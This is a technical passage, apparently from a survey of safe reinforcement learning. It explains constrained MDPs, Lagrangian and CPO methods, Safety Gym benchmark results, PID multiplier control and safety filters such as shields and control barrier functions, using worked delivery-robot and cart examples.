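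It is also harder to compute with. Whether one more scrape breaks the budget depends on the damage so far, which the ordinary state may not record. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, solve this by adding the remaining budget b to the state. Leaving out discounting and the time index, the probability q of overspending then obeys a rule much like the Bellman equation:

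q(s, b) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − c(s, a))

The sum is over the possible next states s′. Lu and Yi round the budget down and each charge up so that any rounding error is on the safe side.

A designer can sometimes use an expected-cost limit in place of a chance constraint. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most this number, so limiting the expected cost to δ also limits the probability to δ. But this limit can be much too strict, because an episode with 50 unsafe steps counts 50 times. If the episode ends at the first unsafe step, the expected cost equals the probability.

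A safety constraint can limit *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost in the worst α share of episodes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples from investment and medicine, where a treatment may have rare but severe side effects. At the 1% level, the robot that scrapes walls has a CVaR of 1. The robot that crashes has a CVaR of 5, because a quarter of the trips in its worst 1% cost 20 and the rest cost nothing. A limit of 2 would therefore rule out the robot that crashes and permit the one that scrapes. It would still permit single trips that cost far more than 2, if enough of the other bad trips are mild.

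**Every episode or every step.** Some limits leave no room for averaging. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. An average over trips would be useless here, since a car that uses little energy on Monday can still run flat on Tuesday. The designer can require the total to stay within the limit with probability 1. The strictest form applies at each step t:

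P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1 for every t

The threshold ξ can change over time, as a speed limit changes along a road. A milder version of the constraint limits the *expected* cost at each step. This prevents a low cost at one step from offsetting a high cost at another, but still permits some risk at every step.

Random disturbances in an environment can make it impossible for any policy to stay safe with certainty. Lin and colleagues therefore try to make safety last as long as possible. In their setting, the probability of remaining in safe states for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where Λ is at most 1. They designed one part of their controller to raise Λ and another to lower the ordinary running cost.

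### Letting the algorithm find the price

Most methods for solving a CMDP still put a price on cost, but they adjust it during training. This price is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. The method starts by writing the limit as an excess, J_C(π) − d, which must not be positive. It then subtracts λ times the excess from the return:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[ J_C(π) − d ]

For the delivery robot, this becomes

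L = 6 + 4q − λ(0.2q − 0.05) = 6 + 0.05λ + (4 − 0.2λ)q

For a given λ, the robot chooses the q that makes L largest. If λ is below 20, the coefficient of q is positive, so q = 1 is best and L = 10 − 0.15λ. If λ is above 20, the coefficient is negative, so q = 0 is best and L = 6 + 0.05λ.

The method then looks for the λ that makes this best value of L as small as possible. A feasible policy has no excess, so subtracting λ times its excess cannot lower its score, and the best L can never be below the best feasible return. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on what the robot can achieve within its limit, and the lowest bound is the most informative. As λ rises from zero, the best L falls until λ = 20 and then rises. At λ = 20 it equals 7, the return of the best mixture.

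The number 20 is also the rate at which the robot's reward rises as the owner loosens the limit. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would let the robot take the fast route on 30% of trips and earn 7.2. That is a gain of 0.2, or 20 times the 0.01 increase in the limit.

In practice nobody can draw these lines in advance, so training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc as the reward. Then it measures the policy's cost and adjusts the multiplier:

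λ ← max( 0, λ + η[ J_C(π) − d ] )

The penalty weight goes up when the cost is over the limit and down when it is under, but never below zero. Since the policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning, the method works with almost any existing algorithm.

Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and a step size of η = 30, and learns the best route perfectly for each value of λ. It first takes the fast route, whose cost is 0.15 over the limit, so λ rises by 4.5 each round. After five rounds λ reaches 22.5 and the robot switches to the slow route. Its cost is now 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls by 1.5 each round, to 21 and then 19.5, and the robot switches back. λ then cycles through 19.5, 24, 22.5 and 21. The robot takes the fast route in one round out of four, which is the right proportion, but it doesn't follow the right policy in any round. If the owner stops training when the robot has just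 learned the fast route, it will take that route every time in service.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in one other place. Every policy scores the same at the balancing multipliers, including the worst, and at any other multipliers the agent's best response breaks a requirement. The delivery robot has this problem too. At the correct multiplier, λ = 20, the factor in front of q is zero, so the robot has no reason to choose q = 0.25.

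One remedy is to average all the policies from training by picking one at random for each episode. With neural networks, this requires storing every version, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the multiplier λ as an extra input, and they keep updating λ after deployment. λ then records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that, in the long run, the agent's averages meet the limits with probability 1 and its return is close to the best possible. The agent may still break a limit for a while and compensate later, so the method suits a monitoring task better than a collision limit.

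When only one policy is best at the penalty weight λ that balances reward against the constraint, the ordinary training loop can converge to that policy. But a real network needs many updates to adapt to a new λ, and λ can overshoot in the meantime.

### When the price gives the right answer

In the robot example, the lowest upper bound and the best feasible return were both 7. In many optimisation problems the bound stays above anything achievable, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. One might expect a gap in reinforcement learning, because return is a complicated, non-convex function of the policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that there is none, under three conditions:

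- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare, which is known as *Slater's condition*. For the robot, the slow route does.
- The agent can choose any policy at all, including randomised ones.

The proof describes a policy by its *occupation measure* ρ(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Return and cost are both weighted sums of ρ. Any mixture of two policies' occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, as with the robot's mixture of routes. In terms of ρ, the problem is therefore a linear program, so every local optimum is global and standard Lagrangian duality applies.

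A neural network cannot represent every policy, so some gap returns. Paternain and colleagues show that this gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ. When γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. They also acknowledge that networks usually output only the mean, and perhaps the spread, of a single distribution. Such a network may be unable to represent a policy like "turn left a quarter of the time and right otherwise".

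A test of the theory used a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the algorithm found the exact best policy for each weight on the safety constraint, the duality gap effectively vanished. When it took a single policy-gradient step each time, the gap shrank more slowly. With a very coarse description of the grid, the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

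The convergence proof for the loop also assumes that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, which is a strong assumption for deep networks. The theorem concerns the value of the best policy, so even a duality gap of zero does not guarantee that the algorithm will return a policy that achieves it.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian loop is meant to meet the limit at the end of training, but on a real machine the policies used during training matter too. Achiam and colleagues designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit.

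The difficulty is to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. CPO has data only from the current policy, πₖ. From these it estimates the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a), which is how much more cost to expect after taking action a in state s than after following πₖ there. The predicted cost of a new policy π is then

J_C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

with states drawn from the old policy's visits and actions from the new policy. A similar formula predicts the return. At the current policy, the prediction matches the true cost in both value and slope. It becomes less accurate as the policies diverge, because the new policy will visit different states.

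CPO therefore searches only within a *trust region*, a set of policies that behave much like the current one. A policy is in this region if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and those of the current policy, averaged over the states visited, is at most κ. Each update picks the policy with the best predicted return among those in the region whose predicted cost is within the limit.

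Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far such an update can exceed the limit:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + M · γ√(2κ) / (1 − γ)²

Here M is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, ignoring its sign. A smaller trust region reduces the possible violation, but dividing by (1 − γ)² makes the bound very loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and M = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the excess to 1 would take a κ about 20,000 times smaller, and the policy would hardly change with each update. Achiam and colleagues accept the looser bound, noting that the steps needed for a full guarantee would be too small to be practical.

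The working algorithm adds further approximations. It treats return and cost as straight lines near the current parameters θ, and the divergence as a quadratic curve. Each update then solves

maximise g·Δθ subject to J_C(πₖ) − d + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ κ

where g and b are the gradients of return and cost, and H describes the curvature of the divergence. All of these are estimates from a limited number of episodes. The multiplier comes out of this small problem and is computed afresh at each update, so it has no history to overshoot from.

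The solution may violate the true limit, so CPO checks it against the sampled data and shortens the step until the predicted cost is acceptable. If no step in the trust region can meet the limit, the algorithm ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

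On simulated robots, CPO kept the cost near its limit for most of training, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's trust region and predictions.

### How much data a guarantee requires

A separate line of theory asks how many episodes an agent needs before it can be confident of meeting a limit. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give answers for problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. If the final policy may miss both the best return and the cost limit by a small amount ε, the number of episodes grows like

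S·A·H³ / ε²

This matches the known minimum for learning *without* a constraint, so in this setting the limit adds almost nothing to the amount of data. If the final policy must meet the limit exactly, the number grows like

S·A·H⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the limit. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, the first formula gives 3.2 million episodes. With ζ = 1, the second gives about 1.3 billion. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show the scale of the difference and don't forecast any real project. Since costs can't be negative, ζ can never be larger than the limit itself. Strict limits therefore make exact compliance expensive, and halving ζ quadruples the data.

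Liu and colleagues guarantee zero violation only for the policy the algorithm returns at the end. That policy is a random mixture of the policies the algorithm ran while learning, some of which may have exceeded the limit. In their measure of violation during learning, episodes below the limit also offset episodes above it.

Other results from 2026 bound violations during learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its algorithm breaks the limit only during an initial estimation phase. This phase can be long, since the bound on its length grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the episode length. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows violations throughout exploration but proves that their total grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

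*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that guarantees against any violation, even in the first episode, usually assume a known policy that stays under the limit by a known margin, and a cap on how much harm a single step can do. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the slow route has zero cost and that no trip can have a cost above 1. It can then try an unknown route on 5% of its trips, because even if every such trip ended in damage, the expected cost would be 0.05. By the CMDP's definition, the robot never violates its limit, although it may have an accident on one trip in twenty.

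For chance constraints, Lu and Yi prove that the required number of samples grows like

S·A·[ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Here ρ is a safety margin on the probability of overspending. It can't exceed the permitted probability δ, so a limit of one failure in a thousand makes 1/ρ² at least a million. The result assumes that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state at will, as in a simulator, and that only a few next states are possible after each action. It also assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may itself take too long to compute.

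All these formulas depend on the number of states and actions in a table. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. The guarantee covers limits on probability as well as on expected cost. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that improves return while satisfying a condition meant to keep the policy within the limit. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a small amount. That amount depends on systematic error in the estimates and on sampling noise, which shrinks with more episodes per update.

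The number of episodes in Mestres and colleagues' theorem rises with the number of parameters. For a small network with 10,000 parameters, gradient estimates no larger than 1 in each component, a sampling error of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of failure per update, the theorem gives about 35 million episodes per update. They did not train on that scale. They combined their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and trained in simulation. The resulting policies controlled a humanoid robot and flew a small drone between obstacles without further training, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

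## Why do agents trained under constraints still break them?

A delivery robot whose CMDP limits damage to 0.05 per trip can still hit walls, both during training and after deployment, partly because the limit permits some collisions. The algorithm may also misestimate the damage or adjust the penalty for it poorly, and the cost function or training conditions may not match reality. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, and much of it from one benchmark and its successors.

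### Safety Gym

OpenAI's Safety Gym benchmark was introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). Its three simulated robots are a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged walker called Doggo. Each robot must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The arena contains danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving blocks, and its layout changes every episode. Combining the three robots, three objectives and two obstacle densities gives 18 constrained tasks. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

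Three constrained algorithms were compared with proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained on reward alone, whose scores were set to 1. The three were PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) with a Lagrange multiplier, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which extends TRPO.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the cost limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
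| PPO, ignoring cost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. On the Doggo tasks, its excess was slightly larger than that of PPO, which ignored cost. These results from Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, contradicted the original CPO paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. They attribute the results to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the earlier test tasks were easier. They also left out the learned danger estimate that the original paper added to the cost, tuned every algorithm by hand, and used only three seeds per task.

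The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the return. Doggo learned to walk well without constraints, but with these methods it earned almost no return, and a robot that barely moves can easily stay within its limit.

Two benchmarks from 2023 extended this work. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added more robots, speed limits, camera input and tasks with several agents, and ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments. They attribute CPO's bad updates to its simplified formulas for return and cost and to the inversion of very large matrices. *GUARD* (2023) also found that Lagrangian methods were safer than CPO and its relatives, which kept their reward high at the expense of safety. On robot arms, however, the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task.

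### What a limit of 25 permits

A cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode means the robot does something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. If a warehouse robot chose an action ten times a second, an eight-hour shift would contain 288 episodes, and the robot could spend 12 minutes of the shift doing something unsafe. For the chiller plant, with its five-minute steps, the same limit would allow about two hours outside the safe range every three and a half days. This might be acceptable if the unsafe event is driving over a painted line, but not if it is touching a person. The benchmark's cost doesn't distinguish a graze from a crash, so the same cost of 25 could represent very different amounts of harm outside the simulator.

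The average cost also doesn't show how the cost varies between episodes. For a task in which a car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* (2022) reports the average along with the 90% and 99% quantiles, the levels that one episode in ten and one in a hundred exceed.

| Method | Average cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
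| Multiplier on CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian method lowered the average a little and left the worst episodes about as bad as before. Every agent, including the unconstrained one, would have met a limit of 25 on the average. The CVaR method, which constrains the worst episodes, improved them much more. The Sauté method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, much as Lu and Yi do for chance constraints. Its return was only slightly lower than CPO's, at 2.81 compared with 2.91.

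Even Sauté's row includes some episodes with high costs. If the 99% quantile is zero, at most one episode in a hundred had any cost, so an overall average of 0.22 means that those episodes had an average cost of at least 22.

### Too few failures to learn from

An algorithm can only enforce a limit on a cost it can estimate. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the fast route, which causes a crash costing 20 on one trip in a hundred, and runs 50 trips between updates. About 60% of these batches will contain no crash, so the measured cost will be zero and the algorithm will lower the multiplier λ by 1.5, using the earlier step size of 30. A batch with one crash gives a measured cost of 0.4, twice the true figure, and raises λ by 10.5. The estimates are right on average, but few individual batches provide useful information.

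Besides the total cost, the policy update needs an estimate of which actions caused that cost, and a second network usually learns this from the same batches. After a run of trips without a crash, that network has learned to predict no cost on the fast route. As the agent gets better at avoiding crashes, the network receives fewer examples of them.

Ray and colleagues see a basic limit in standard methods without a replay buffer, because the agent must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A buffer preserves old failures for a while, but Lipton and colleagues found that they can disappear from it or become too rare to affect learning. Existing records from a real system can't make up for the missing failures either, because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, violations are likely to be very rare in them.

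Safety Gym largely avoids the problem of rare accidents. For its two simpler robots, each update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so an agent exactly at the safety limit would have supplied about 750 unsafe steps to learn from. Good results in Safety Gym are therefore little evidence of how well an agent would learn on a machine that has one accident a year.

### Violations before the policy is safe

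Most Lagrangian methods aim to satisfy the limit once training has finished. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. The algorithm may therefore run many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Starting with a small multiplier, which is common, makes this worse. The example in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's companion library SafePO, starts the multiplier at 0.001, so cost has almost no influence on the early updates.

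Even an agent that stayed at Safety Gym's limit throughout training would do a great deal of damage, because the limit allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. Ray and colleagues trained the point and car robots for 10 million steps, which would allow 250,000 unsafe steps, and the Doggo robot for 100 million, which would allow 2.5 million.

For this reason they recommend reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost. They admit that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same average as a steady one.

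### A price that reacts too late

The multiplier λ itself can cause such swings. The delivery robot's balancing value is λ = 20. A greedy agent always takes the fast route when λ is just below that value and never takes it when λ is just above, so a 1% change in λ can reduce the expected cost from 0.2 to zero.

The same kind of jump occurs when the policy stays fixed and the multiplier changes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the multiplier's exact best response is zero when the policy's cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value when the cost is above it, even if the cost is known perfectly. The paper replaces this jump with a smooth transition.

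A neural network learns gradually, so the robot would drift between the two routes instead of switching at once. Let q be the share of trips on the fast route, and suppose q changes at a speed proportional to the fast route's advantage:

dq/dt = a(4 − 0.2λ)

dλ/dt = η(0.2q − 0.05)

Here a is the speed at which the policy learns and η the speed at which the multiplier changes. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

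d²q/dt² = −0.04aη(q − 0.25)

This is the equation of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. As long as q stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays above zero, q swings around the correct value of 0.25 and never settles. q peaks when λ reaches 20, and the robot keeps exceeding its limit until q falls back to 0.25. By then λ is at its furthest above 20, so the robot becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the cycle repeats.

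Stooke and colleagues found oscillations or overshoot in more than half of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In one Doggo task, the multiplier lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the robot example. Control engineers know this pattern from *integral control*, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error. The ordinary multiplier update is a form of integral control because λ is a running total of past excess cost.

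Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in industry whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. At each update it sets

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

Δ is the current excess, J_C(π) − d. I is the running total of the excess, kept at zero or above. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set how strongly the rule responds to each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to the ordinary update.

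The proportional term makes λ respond at once to the current excess. In the robot example, with K_I in place of η, it adds friction to the spring:

d²q/dt² = −0.04a[ K_I(q − 0.25) + K_P dq/dt ]

The oscillations now gradually stop, and q settles at 0.25. The derivative term raises the penalty while the constrained quantity is still rising towards its limit.

In the Doggo experiments, proportional control removed most of the oscillation, and derivative control prevented the initial overshoot. Raising the integral gain K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but at a high setting the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With proportional control, the agents achieved both high returns and low violations, which the ordinary update had not done at any setting.

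The controller still needs tuning. Stooke and colleagues chose its constants by hand, and the right constants depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as making the constants ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient, and training then looked nearly the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

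PID control still responds to the average cost only after measuring it, and controlling an average better cannot rule out a rare disaster. It also does not always outperform the ordinary update. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between the two, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a successor that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The method includes PID and the ordinary update as special cases, and has so far been tested only in simulation.

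### How much return safety costs

The most thorough study of the multiplier is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They made 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, and plotted return against cost. The upper edge of each plot, the *Pareto frontier*, shows the highest return achieved at each cost. They then compared the best fixed value with the ordinary update and a PID controller at two cost limits.

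In the task where a point robot drives to a goal, the averages over ten seeds were:

| Method | Limit 10: return | Limit 10: cost | Limit 25: return | Limit 25: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 5.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary update | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| PID controller | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |

None of the three methods stayed within the limit of 25, though two exceeded it only slightly. Tightening the limit to 10 reduced the ordinary method's return by about 70%. The PID controller's return was high at the tighter limit because it broke that limit.

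The trade-off between return and safety cost differs from task to task. When a point robot circles an arena, reducing the cost to about 20 lowers the return only a little, but reducing it further lowers the return a lot. For a one-legged hopper with a speed limit, the return-cost frontier is steep at low costs, flatter in the middle and steep again at high costs. A cost limit of 25 may therefore be strict in one task and lenient in another. No update rule was best throughout, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits.

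Across the eight tasks and two limits, the ordinary update exceeded the limit on average in 4 of 16 cases, while the PID controller and the best fixed multiplier each exceeded it in 7. Choosing that multiplier required the whole sweep of training runs. The comparison puts PID control at a disadvantage because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with no derivative term and a proportional constant of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues used constants between 0.1 and 1, although the two programs may not be directly comparable. The first version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that PID control reduces oscillation but needs careful tuning to do better consistently.

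Some seeds also break the limit even when the method meets it on average. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should therefore train with a stricter limit than they need. On a steep part of the frontier between reward and safety, that margin would give up a lot of reward.

The multiplier's starting value and learning rate also matter. In tests reported in *CSPO* (2026), PPO with a multiplier often became overly cautious when λ started high, and could exceed the limit for a long time or oscillate around it when λ started low. The paper's method, which corrects the policy more directly when it exceeds the limit, recovered better from a bad starting value but was still somewhat sensitive to it.

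Newer algorithms have improved the trade-off between return and safety in some tasks. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), the proposed method broke the constraint in 0.48% of episodes when driving a car to a goal, while a competing method did so in 6.56%. Its return was 28.6, compared with 30.7 for the competing method. With a racing car, it also had fewer violations than its rivals, but lost more return. In *CAPSULE* (2026), TRPO with a multiplier again earned higher returns but had many more violations than the paper's method, which learns a model of the robot's movements. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that its method met the limits on every task tested. The method adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian to stabilize learning, because an oscillating multiplier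 can repeatedly lead an agent back to policies with high reward and high risk.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two new methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium environments. Both usually achieved higher returns than CPO with similar or lower levels of violation, but in two environments neither found a policy that met the limit.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods on eight tasks in a faster simulator. Each run lasted 500 million steps, fifty times as long as the 2019 runs with the simpler robots. Even with this much training, no method was best across the tasks, and learning safely from camera images remained largely unsolved.

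### Harm that the cost does not count

A policy can stay within its cost limit and still do harm that nobody included in the cost function. Safety Gym contains an accidental example. Its easier goal-reaching tasks place a fragile vase in the arena, but knocking it over adds nothing to the cost, so a robot could do so in every episode and still record zero cost.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues find that operators and product managers of real systems often take safety limits for granted and never specify them. Their own experiments show how specific these limits have to be. For a task where a cart swings a pole upright, they set separate limits on the cart's position, its acceleration and the pole's speed near the top. They first trained an agent that ignored the limits and counted its violations. The violations were concentrated in the period when the cart swung back and forth, which a single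 total per episode would not show.

The agents received a reward that was a weighted mix of task performance and the number of limits satisfied. As the weight on the limits increased, the agents soon began to respect them, but too much weight quickly damaged task performance. A limit that wasn't listed would not have affected the reward.

Some researchers object that constraints only move the problem of describing good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues accept that people will make mistakes in writing costs, but they still see an advantage in keeping costs separate from rewards. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for teaching it to assemble another. They also suggest learning cost functions from human judgements, as researchers already do with rewards. Their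 experiments used hand-written costs, so they did not test either idea.

### When conditions change

A well-trained constrained policy often has no safety margin. If more risk would bring more reward, the best policy takes as much risk as the constraint allows. The delivery robot's ideal policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips, which puts its expected cost per trip exactly at the limit of 0.05. If a wet floor raises the fast route's cost from 0.2 to 0.3, the same policy's expected cost rises to 0.075, 50% over the limit.

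Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made a trained robot fail by changing one of its physical properties, but in those tests they measured lost return, not constraint violations. Expected cost depends on the environment just as expected return does, so the guarantee from training also no longer holds when the environment changes. They also tried varying the physical properties during training, and the agents learned more slowly as the range of conditions widened.

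A change of task can have a similar effect. Ray and colleagues warn that an agent retrained for a new job under the same safety rules may forget how to follow them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to adjust the multiplier after deployment, which would eventually make the delivery robot more careful on a wet floor. But the multiplier would rise only after the extra collisions appeared in the measured cost.

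## Can a safety filter keep every action safe?

A safety filter is meant to prevent even the first collision, without waiting for a multiplier to rise. The policy proposes an action, the filter predicts where it would lead, and the machine carries it out only if the resulting state is in the *safe set*, the states from which some course of action keeps the system out of harm indefinitely. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safe action, usually the one nearest to the original. A filter works with any policy, unlike a constraint trained into one.

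A state can lie outside the safe set even though nothing has gone wrong yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A filter must therefore look ahead. The main designs differ in what the designer must supply to make this possible and in what they guarantee.

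| Design | What the designer must supply | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shield built from logical rules | The rules, and a coarse model that covers everything the environment can do | The system never breaks a rule while the model holds |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, and a formula for the distance from danger | The system stays in the safe set if the equations and sensors are right |
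| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, and limits on actions and disturbances | The same, for the largest possible safe set, apart from numerical error |
| Learned correction layer | A measurable safety signal, and records of how actions change it | Nothing strict, because the predictions can be wrong |
| Learned recovery policy | Examples of harm, and usually some way back from danger | Nothing strict, for the same reason |

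### Shields built from logical rules

Alshiekh and colleagues call their filter a *shield*. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at every step or at the next one. In their worked example, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn to save heating energy within these rules.

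The shield needs only a coarse model of the water and no information about energy. In this model, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. A program turns the rules and the model into a game with 602 states. The environment picks any flows that the model permits, the controller picks the valve setting, and the controller loses if it breaks a rule. The program finds every state from which the controller can guarantee that it never loses. The shield then permits only valve settings that are certain to lead to such a state.

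The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres could reach its limit. Below 4 litres, the shield keeps the valve open, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rules throughout training and use, however badly the agent learns. They also prove that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. But if a faulty pump delivered 3 litres per second, the tank would no longer fit the model. Such cases count as wins for the controller in the game, so the shield is not designed to handle them.

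### A cart and a wall

Robots move continuously, and a short list of states describes them poorly. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter lets h shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The permitted rate falls to zero at the edge, so the system can approach the edge but can't cross it.

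If a cart drives towards a wall at speed v, and h is its distance from the wall in metres, then h shrinks at rate v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, a cart 2 metres from the wall may drive at no more than 2 m/s. If the policy requests 3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s. Even if the policy always requests full speed, the cart slows as it nears the wall and never hits it. Its distance after t seconds is 2e⁻ᵗ metres, which is about 27 centimetres after two seconds and 10 after three.

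When the cart can move in several directions, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the requested one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step as a projection. If the requested velocity is 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

All this depends on measuring h correctly. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too far, the filter permits a speed of h + 0.3, which is still 0.3 m/s at the moment of contact. A cart driving at this limit from 2 metres away hits the wall after about two seconds. Subtracting 0.3 metres from every reading would prevent this, but if the error can go either way, the cart may then stop 0.6 metres short.

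The filter must also act often enough. A controller that updated only every 1.5 seconds would set the speed to 2 m/s at 2 metres, and the cart would hit the wall before the next update. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the continuous rule carries over to step-by-step control with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The paper regards steps of up to a hundredth of a second as typical.

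### Working backwards from the crash

So far the cart could change its speed instantly. If its brakes can instead slow it by at most 1 m/s every second, stopping from speed v takes v²/2 metres. The barrier rule permits 4 m/s at 4 metres from the wall, but the cart needs 8 metres to stop from that speed. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier for a cart with inertia, because the filter allows an action that makes a crash inevitable.

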